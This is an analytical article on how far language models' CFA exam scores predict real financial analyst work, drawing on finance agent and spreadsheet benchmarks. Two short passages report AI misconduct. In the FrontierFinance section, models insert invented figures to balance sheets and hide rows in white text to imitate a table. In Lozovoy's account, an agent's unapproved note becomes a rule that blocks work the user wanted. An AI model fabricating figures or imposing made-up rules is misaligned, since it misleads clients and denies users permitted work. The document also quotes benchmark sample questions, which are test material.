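CFA exam writers don't need to test whether a candidate remembers what a client said last week, asks a colleague when a table looks wrong, or can spend three days on one valuation without losing track of the assumptions, because nearly every candidate can. Candidates also have years of study or work behind them, and they need relevant work experience and professional references to earn the charter. A model may have the untested abilities too, but it didn't need them to pass, so a bank that wants to use the model has to check for them separately.

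A pass is weaker evidence of a skill when most test-takers without the skill also pass. Suppose that half of 100 job applicants can spot an unrealistic growth forecast. Of those 50, 60% pass the exam, and of the other 50, 20% do. Then 30 of the 40 who pass have the skill, so a pass raises the probability that an applicant has it from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that half of the leading models have the skill, and that 99% of those with it and 95% of those without it pass. A pass then raises the probability from 50% to only 51%.

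Nobody knows the real percentages for models, but all six reasoning models that Patel and colleagues tested passed all three levels. A pass therefore doesn't distinguish the good valuers among them from the poor ones, though it does separate them from weaker models that fail.

Abilities might go together in models too, since a developer that improves a model's exam scores often improves its other scores. But at least one result is a reason not to rely on this. The four sizes of Qwen3 mentioned earlier differed widely at Level II but hardly at all on questions about company reports.

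Employers may also value the exam as a signal. In economics, a signal is something that takes money or effort to get, but is easier to get for people who have the quality an employer wants. A diligent person will find roughly 900 hours of study easier than a careless one will. In Bet On It's *Signaling with the CFA*, a candidate writes that most of the exam topics are irrelevant to his job. He is carrying on because people in portfolio management expect it, and because charterholders hold a disproportionate share of the management jobs around him. His is only one account, but it shows how a pass can help a career without improving anyone's work. A model's pass has no such value, because it costs about a cent per question and is not evidence of diligence.

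Exam questions are also more neutral than many requests at work, where a portfolio manager may hint at the answer he wants. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (Tait and Pisaneschi, 2026), a CFA Institute report, examines how human and model biases enter investment work. According to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), prompt framing affected how nine OpenAI models scored hypothetical investment cases, most strongly when they assessed drawdowns (falls in value from a peak) and client retention. People are susceptible to framing too, so this doesn't show that models are worse than analysts, but a CFA score doesn't measure the effect.

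### Do charterholders do better work?

Researchers have looked for a link between the CFA charter and good work since the 1990s. *Are CFA Charterholders Better Equity Fund Managers?* (Shukla and Singh, 1994) compared US stock funds that had at least one charterholder as manager with funds that had none. According to the Los Angeles Times' *It May Pay to Check If Fund Manager's a CFA*, the study covered 233 funds from July 1988 to December 1992. Funds with a charterholder returned an average of 1.18% a month and the others 1.07%, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points a year before compounding. The charterholders' funds were also riskier, and the difference in returns wasn't statistically significant for every type of fund. About 60% of the charterholders' funds did worse than the S&P 500.

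Stronger evidence comes from sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and recommend shares to investors. CFA Institute's *Assessing the Worth of the CFA® Program (Summary)* (2018) describes a study by Kang, Li and Su of 9,843 of these analysts in the United States between 1993 and 2015, about a third of them charterholders. For each analyst, the team built an imaginary portfolio that bought the shares the analyst rated highly and bet against those rated poorly. The charter was associated with returns about 4.7% a year higher, after allowing for risk. It also raised an analyst's chance of making a well-known annual list of top analysts by about two percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

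The team tried to adjust for the possibility that people who take the exams are more able to begin with and that charterholders work at better firms, but such adjustments are never complete. CFA Institute has an interest in the result and publishes the journal in which the study appeared.

Evidence on fund managers is more mixed. *Manager Characteristics* (Clare, Sherman and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,291 managers of US stock funds from 1990 to 2015 and measures skill as the return left after accounting for four common sources of risk and return, such as movements in the whole market. The CFA charter had a positive but statistically insignificant link with skill when each manager's time at each fund was a separate record, but the link was significant when each manager's funds were joined into one career record.

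They also tested whether good performance lasts, by ranking managers each month on their previous three years and tracking the next month's returns. Good performance was more persistent among managers without the charter, but experience explained much of the difference. In BNN Bloomberg's *CFA study casts doubt on whether passing test is key*, Clare suggests that the charter is partly a sign of less experience, since many older managers never took it.

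Other studies also differ on whether charterholders perform better. *The Earnings Forecast Accuracy of Financial Analysts Who are CFA Charterholders* (Fortin and Michelson, 2006) found that charterholders forecast company earnings more accurately than other analysts. *Do CFA Charterholders Make Better Hedge Fund Managers?* (Zheng and Osmer, 2024) found that hedge fund managers with the charter earned better returns for the risk they took. But *Are You Smarter than a CFA'er?* (Dincer, Gregory-Allen and Shawky, 2013) found no clear difference in returns, though charterholders ran less risky portfolios. CXO Advisory describes the sample as 890 share and bond portfolios in the fairly calm years from 2005 to 2007.

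On balance, charterholders seem to do somewhat better, and the evidence is more consistent for analysts than for fund managers. If this advantage comes from knowing the curriculum, a model that knows the curriculum could have it too. The 4.7% that remained after the adjustments for ability gives this explanation some support. But if the advantage comes from the kind of person who finishes the programme, a model's pass is no evidence that the model has it.

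But everyone in these studies already worked in investment. The results therefore estimate what the charter adds for people whom an employer had already chosen and who could do the rest of the job, not what the knowledge is worth without those other abilities. Some of those abilities seem to come from work experience. Andres, Brochet and colleagues, in *Sell-side analysts with accounting experience*, found that analysts who had worked in accounting made more accurate earnings forecasts and more profitable sell recommendations.

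### The case for the exam, and the replies

There is still a good case for using the exam. CFA Institute keeps the content relevant to the job by surveying practitioners. Yao and colleagues argue that the exams mirror real financial analysis. According to CFA Institute, regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore treat the charter as a mark of competence. NYU Stern's *AI Passes Wall Street's Toughest Exam*, a summary of the Level III study by Shetty and colleagues, calls the exam the industry's gold standard and argues that models should meet the industry's strict standards before firms trust them with significant decisions.

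Passing the exam is a sensible minimum requirement. A model that can't value a bond or recognise a conflict of interest shouldn't be advising anyone, so a clear fail is strong evidence against using it, provided the test set-up isn't to blame. A pass is weaker evidence for a model than for a person. When practitioners describe what a newcomer to the profession must learn, they probably leave out what they would expect of any educated adult, which a model may lack. The practice analysis therefore supports extrapolating from exam results to performance at work for human candidates, but for a model it supports only the claim that the knowledge is relevant.

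In *AI Can Pass the CFA® Exam, But It Cannot Replace Analysts* (2025), a CFA Institute blog post that doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views, Ingrid Tierens of Goldman Sachs argues that the exam especially suits AI because it has a defined body of knowledge, a standard format, plenty of similar training material and a pass mark well below 100%. She expects employers to ask candidates how they would use the curriculum to assess the effect of uncertain tariffs on an industry's supply chain, rather than whether some investments suit a hypothetical client.

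A reader replied in the comments that this defends analysts but not the exam. If good analysts have skills that AI lacks and the exam doesn't test them, then a pass doesn't show that a person has them either. A comment under the name of Christopher Wiese, the institute's managing director for education, pointed to the charter's other requirements, which are work experience, references and a yearly commitment to a code of ethics. That is a reasonable defence of the charter, but it doesn't rebut the reader's point about the exam, because none of these requirements is part of the exam.

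Kanokogi, a charterholder, makes a broader claim in his post of October 2026: "Whatever we have managed to write down, AI has now mastered." He argues that what matters is what the profession has not written down, and he expects analysts to spend less time producing research and more time judging whether an AI system's work is good enough. "Mastered" goes a little too far, given the ethics and performance measurement scores. It is also unclear how much of an analyst's judgement is unwritten, since investors publish letters, research reports and accounts of their mistakes, which models can learn from. Another reader of the 2025 post asked whether judgement is more than an algorithm, and whether AI might match the median analyst in five or ten years.

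CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026), by Markus Schuller and five co-authors, compares AI benchmarks to backtests, which are trials of an investment strategy on past data. Backtests routinely make strategies look better than they turn out to be, and Schuller and his co-authors say benchmarks similarly overstate the reliability of AI decisions. The comparison fits one problem described earlier, since a researcher who tries several prompts and reports the highest score is doing much the same as an investor who tries many strategies and keeps the best result. But the post doesn't estimate how much CFA scores overstate reliability.

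### What happened with the bar exam

Lawyers have had a similar argument about the bar exam. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, placing it at about the 90th percentile of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) examined which test takers the model was being compared with, and found that the 90th percentile roughly matched figures for February sittings in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July.

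| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | About 90th | – |
| July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The rows use the same GPT-4 answers and differ only in the comparison group. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems in the essay grading, so the essay percentiles may be too high as well.

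Comparisons with CFA candidates have the same weakness. The six reasoning models beat 300Hours' estimates of the 90th percentile at Levels I and II, but those estimates include candidates who failed. Nobody outside CFA Institute can properly repeat Martínez's exercise, because the institute doesn't publish candidates' scores as percentages of correct answers. The correction would probably be small at Level I, where Gemini 3.0 Pro's 97.6% is far above the estimated 90th percentile of 84%, but it could be larger at Level III, where scores are lower and half of each one depends on an LLM judge. Even a correct percentile would only rank a model among people taking an exam, so it would be no better than the pass as evidence of how well the model would work for clients.

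### Do models surpass mid-level analysts?

According to Patel and colleagues, the leading models already exceed the "expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts" and could reach senior level in future. Their evidence is the models' scores on 980 mock exam questions. They did not give the questions to analysts for comparison or test the models on other work.

If "expertise" means the knowledge the exam covers, the claim about entry-level analysts is mostly fair. Students can take Level I before they graduate, and many people start work as analysts without having passed any level. The models also easily exceed the estimated pass marks. But the claim doesn't hold for every topic, because the models' results in ethics and performance measurement are weak.

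The claim about mid-level analysts has no such support. CFA Institute chooses material that suits an early-career generalist, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a model has the expertise of an analyst with ten years of experience.

The paper's limitations section covers the use of another company's mock exams, the automated marking and the risk of leaked questions, all of which concern the accuracy of the exam scores. It doesn't address whether the scores predict performance in an analyst's work, although the sentence about analysts depends on that. The paper's conclusion is more careful and claims only that models have largely mastered the "codified knowledge base" of Levels I and II, which the scores support outside ethics. To support the stronger claim, the team would have had to give the same assignments to models and to analysts at both career stages, and have experienced reviewers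 mark the results without knowing who or what had produced them.

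## How do models with high exam scores do on tasks closer to an analyst's job?

Models that score above 90% on CFA mock exams score lower on most tests that imitate an analyst's work, though their scores on these tests are rising quickly. In autumn 2026 the best model earned 69% on research questions about company filings, and the best on a set of spreadsheet tasks earned 77%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with exam scores because the questions and marking differ, so it is more useful to compare models with people on the same task, with each other, and over time.

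The Corran Tools question worked through earlier gives the candidate every figure she needs. An analyst would have to find the company's annual report, search a few hundred pages for the figures and decide whether last year was typical. She would have to notice if a figure was missing or the managers' forecast looked too optimistic, and build the valuation in a spreadsheet that a colleague could check and update. She might need to ask the client what the valuation was for, and she would be responsible if it was wrong. The newer tests cover the searching, the reading and the spreadsheet, but they cover missing and false information only a little and don't include a client.

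### Research questions about company filings

Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, tests agents, which are models that use tools such as search to carry out a task in many steps. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, for which experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote 537 questions. The agent can search the web and EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings, and store pages to consult later. Its instructions forbid it to interact with the user, so it can't ask what an unclear question means.

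A sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) asks for the percentage change, from the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2024, in the number of shares Netflix bought back. The expert who answered it found Netflix on EDGAR, opened two annual reports, located the table of share purchases in each and added up the three months of each quarter. The total fell 79%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827. The arithmetic is easier than in the Corran Tools question, and nearly all the work is finding the right tables.

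An LLM judge marks each answer against points from the expert's answer. One question asks how the gross profit per car at Carvana, a used-car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. The expert gave both figures ($2,852 and $7,196), the annual growth rate of 20.3%, which is (7,196 / 2,852)^(1/5) − 1, and two reasons for the increase. The judge counts an answer as correct only if it includes all five points and doesn't contradict the expert's answer. Requiring the reasons is harsh here, since the question asks only how the figure changed.

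OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in 2025, at 46.8%. This is an average over nine question types, which gives less weight to the easy types that make up more than half of the set. o3 took about three minutes and $3.79 per question, while the experts took about 17 minutes at an estimated cost of $25.66. Bigeard and colleagues conclude that there is a substantial gap between models and human experts. But the experts' own answers were the answer key, and nobody measured how often another expert would match them, so the size of the gap is unknown.

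By May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% on a revised version with rechecked questions and a newer judge. Vals AI then introduced a harder test, described in *Finance Agent v2* (2026), with 927 questions aimed at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. An answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero, while one that misses only lesser points earns partial credit. Gemini 3.5 Flash led in June with 57.9%. The best scores passed 70% on questions about quarterly earnings, but no model got above 23% on financial modelling or on precedents, which involve working out what buyers paid in past takeovers relative to the companies' earnings.

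Some of these answer keys are open to dispute, like those in the CFA sets. US health insurers owe their customers a rebate if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. One question asks whether Centene had to pay a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and the key requires "no" for both years. A model answered that Centene as a whole had stayed above the threshold, but that regulators apply the rule state by state and plan by plan. It cited $87.5 million that a subsidiary owed customers in Missouri in 2025. The judges marked it down for not giving a plain "no". If the Missouri figure is right, the model's answer is better than the key.

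On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Vals AI's *Finance Agent* version 2.1 leaderboard with 69.5%, at $4.83 and about three and a half minutes per question. The order near the top means little because Google's Gemini 4 Neon was less than a point behind and the top 19 models were within about six points of each other. One of them, Meta's Muse Ember, scored 63.8% at $0.06 per question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked 27th with 60.8%.

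### Marking the steps as well as the answer

*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades the whole derivation, because a final figure can be right by luck or wrong because of one slip at the end. Most of the team worked at Rogo, which sells AI software to financial firms. The 928 questions were written by 52 practitioners, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors, and have about 17 checks each on average.

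In one question, the agent must calculate how much annual recurring revenue would grow in a year at the business division of Udemy, which sells online courses. The question assumes that the division keeps the same share of revenue from all existing customers as it now keeps from large ones, and adds $25 million from new customers. The agent has to find the starting revenue, $527.2 million, and the share, 97%. Keeping 97% leaves $511.4 million, and adding $25 million gives $536.4 million, which is growth of 1.74%. An agent earns ten points for the final figure, or four if it finds only the two starting figures.

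Another question depends on an accounting choice that an exam vignette would normally settle. Dayforce, a software company, reported an adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million for 2024. The user regards software development as a real cost and asks whether the profit is overstated. The agent has to find out that the company deducted neither the development spending nor its later write-off from this figure. Subtracting the year's spending of $90.1 million gives $320.4 million. If the company had already deducted the write-off, subtracting the spending too would have counted much the same cost twice.

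Two LLM judges read everything the agent did, including its searches and calculations. The best of the ten agents tested earned 58.8% of the points. The score would probably be higher on an analyst's ordinary work, because the question writers first tried each question on leading agents and aimed to make it hard for them. Wang and colleagues present the set as a frontier test, not a representative sample of analysts' work. The question writers also ask for objective answers and state any non-obvious assumptions, so an agent rarely has to choose or defend a growth rate.

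### Building the spreadsheet

*FrontierFinance* comes closest to the comparison that Patel and colleagues needed to support their claim about mid-level analysts, because people and language models did the same assignments and finance experts graded both. Each of its 25 tasks requires a complete financial model in Excel. In one, a private equity firm is considering buying the games company Electronic Arts largely with borrowed money (a leveraged buyout). The agent has to take the accounts from SEC filings, forecast the business, schedule the debt repayments, calculate the investors' return and prepare slides on the deal.

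Experts marked ten of the tasks by hand, with these results.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Tasks with a higher score than the human's | – | 3 | 2 |
| Average hours per task | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Workbooks that would be quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 | 2 | 6 |

An average task took a person about four times as long as the whole Level II exam. The models were good at extracting information and explaining a deal in words, but their workbooks often failed as tools. The models typed in numbers where formulas belonged. In the Corran Tools case, a typed-in $32.93 would look right but would not change to $27.96 when someone lowered the growth rate to 3%. In several cases the models inserted invented figures to make a balance sheet balance. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with some of the text in white, to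 imitate a table that Excel produces with a single built-in function.

The human experts' workbooks, by contrast, mostly worked, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as a constant growth rate with no reason given. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that machines will do the mechanics while people supply the judgement. The pattern may not hold generally, since the comparison covered only ten tasks and two models from early 2026.

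An LLM judge marked all 25 tasks and gave GPT-5.4 87.5% and Opus 4.6 83.0%, far above the experts' marks on the ten tasks they graded. The judge's marks were consistently too high, so spreadsheet scores that rely on LLM judges may be too high as well. On the CFA essays, however, the LLM judge was stricter than the charterholder.

In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), the agent receives the source files, so it doesn't have to search for data. In one task, it plays an associate at a private equity firm and uses a software company's customer records to build a four-tab workbook showing how much revenue the company gained, lost and kept. The agent does each task twice, and each attempt counts for half of the score. In one attempt, it fills in a supplied template, and the grader compares the cells with the experts' workbook. In the other, it starts without a template and earns partial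 credit for numbers, formulas and presentation.

Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7% on 20 October 2026. When it started from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if an earlier mistake put a wrong number in one of them. Such mistakes matter most in long chains of calculation. If each of 20 linked steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the final figure is right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The model scored 87% on summaries of company records and 70% on both buyouts and discounted cash flow valuations.

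### Whole assignments

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Five are in finance and insurance: customer service representatives, financial and investment analysts, financial managers, personal financial advisers, and agents who sell securities and other financial services. In one task, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*, investment bankers had to describe the competitors in last-mile delivery. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

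Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that GPT-4o came last with 12.4% and that the models did relatively poorly on financial managers' tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% of the comparisons on Excel files but only 14% on plain text. These figures describe models from 2025 and are now badly out of date.

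*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects, not limited to finance, and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best model still falls short of the human standard on most projects, but its score is more than 16 times the best score 13 months earlier.

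Spreadsheet scores have risen almost as steeply. On the Excel test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scored 26.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had reached 72.2% by October 2026. Anthropic's small Haiku model went from 22.7% in version 4.5 to 59.0% in version 5.5. These comparisons are fairer than those between versions of Finance Agent, because every model did the same tasks under the same marking. The six-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the human experts in *FrontierFinance* dates from April 2026, and newer models may have closed it. Nobody has published a human score for the Excel test, so it isn't clear whether a junior banker would score above or below 77%.

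### Exam scores beside job scores

Few models have scores on both kinds of test, and Claude Fable 5.2 is newer than all the CFA studies. The table pairs scores for nine models. The essay scores are the charterholder's marks from Shetty and colleagues. The Level II scores come from Yao and colleagues for the OpenAI models of 2024 and 2025, and from Lin and colleagues for the two models of 2026.

| Model | CFA test | CFA score (%) | Job test | Job score (%) |
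|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Level III essays | 83.2 | Finance Agent, 2025 | 28.4 |
| o4-mini | Level III essays | 79.9 | Finance Agent, 2025 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Level III essays | 77.9 | Finance Agent, 2025 | 44.3–45.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Level III essays | 68.5 | Finance Agent, 2025 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | Level III essays | 64.4 | Finance Agent, 2025 | 20.0 |
| o1 | Level II | 89.3 | Finance Agent, 2025 | 21.4 |
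| o3-mini | Level II | 79.8 | Finance Agent, 2025 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | Level II | 59.5 | Finance Agent, 2025 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Level II | 93.9 | Excel modelling | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Level II | 93.9 | Excel modelling | 72.3 |

The two rankings agree only loosely. Among the five models with essay scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are the bottom two on both tests, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from third to first, swapping places with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is the average for unrelated ones. With five models, a correlation of 0.6 or more would occur by chance about one time in six.

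The Level II scores match the job scores even less closely. o3-mini scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the exam but seven points lower on the research questions. o1 led GPT-4o by 30 points on the exam but by only 1.4 points on the research questions, which is within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same Level II score and are less than a point apart at Level III, but their scores on the Excel test are 20 points apart. That test used a February 2026 preview of the Gemini model, which may account for a little of the gap.

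Skill with tools probably explains much of the mismatch, since CFA questions don't require tools. Bigeard and colleagues found that the better agents searched more persistently, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate because it stopped after few searches. Models also rank differently from one job test to another. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored almost 13 points below GPT-6 Astra on the spreadsheets but five points above it on version 2.1 of Finance Agent. A bank would therefore learn most from testing models on the task it wants them to do.

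Results can differ even on knowledge questions about a related subject. The Daily Upside's *AI Bots Passed the CFA Level III Exam* contrasts the Level III results with a test of 46 models on estate planning, in which some models failed more than half the time. EncorEstate Plans, which ran the test, is in the estate-planning business and so has an interest in showing that clients shouldn't rely on chatbots.

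### When the wording favours one answer

CFA Institute's framing study tested whether models respond differently when the same figures are presented differently, which an exam with neutral vignettes can't measure. Tait and Pisaneschi sent 900 prompts to each of the nine OpenAI models across ten scenarios, including credit defaults and stress tests. Within each scenario, only the presentation of the figures changed. In one case, according to EconoTimes, the prompt described the same year as either 77% client retention or 23% churn, the share of clients who left.

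They then tried several remedies. Explaining framing bias in the prompt made little difference. Using a separate language model to detect and rewrite slanted prompts helped in most cases. Having a person put both the positive and the negative reading into the prompt worked best. But that person has to notice the slant first, and a portfolio manager who hopes to hear that a fund is doing well may miss it.

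The study covered only hypothetical cases and one company's models, so it can't show how much money a slanted prompt would cost. Other companies' models seem to have the same weakness. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 investment questions and 48 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers found framing effects, anchoring (leaning too heavily on a number seen earlier) and loss aversion. Sirmans, one of the researchers, isn't surprised, because the models learned from human data.

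### What went wrong in one research process

*What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) describes one quarterly cycle of AI-assisted research on about twenty companies. Lozovoy wanted to ask the same questions in the same order about every company, and to keep evidence from filings, calculations and investment judgement separate. Consistency proved easier to achieve than the rest.

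In one failure, two sentences that an AI agent wrote as a working thought ended up in the record of the project's rules. Nobody had approved them, but they weren't marked as provisional, so later agents treated them as a rule, which eventually blocked work that Lozovoy wanted. A mock exam can't reveal this kind of error because a model's answers to one question set don't affect the next. Lozovoy's remedies are ordinary office practices: approving rules, keeping sources traceable, and keeping gaps and unfinished work visible.

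Kanokogi adds that agents may overlook assumptions that contradict each other, or claims by a company's managers that an experienced analyst would question. The research tests above barely measure whether agents catch these problems. The Electronic Arts task requires the agent to use the assumptions in the brief wherever they conflict with the company's filings.

Other practitioners report better results. In CFA Institute's *Most Asset Managers Already 'Use AI.' Few Turn It Into Alpha* (2026), a manager who has run a live share portfolio with nine AI "digital analysts" for a year credits a screening model with two of his better recent investments. Both companies were worth more than €10 billion, and their appeal was easy to miss. The model did the searching, but he made the decision to buy and was responsible for the result.
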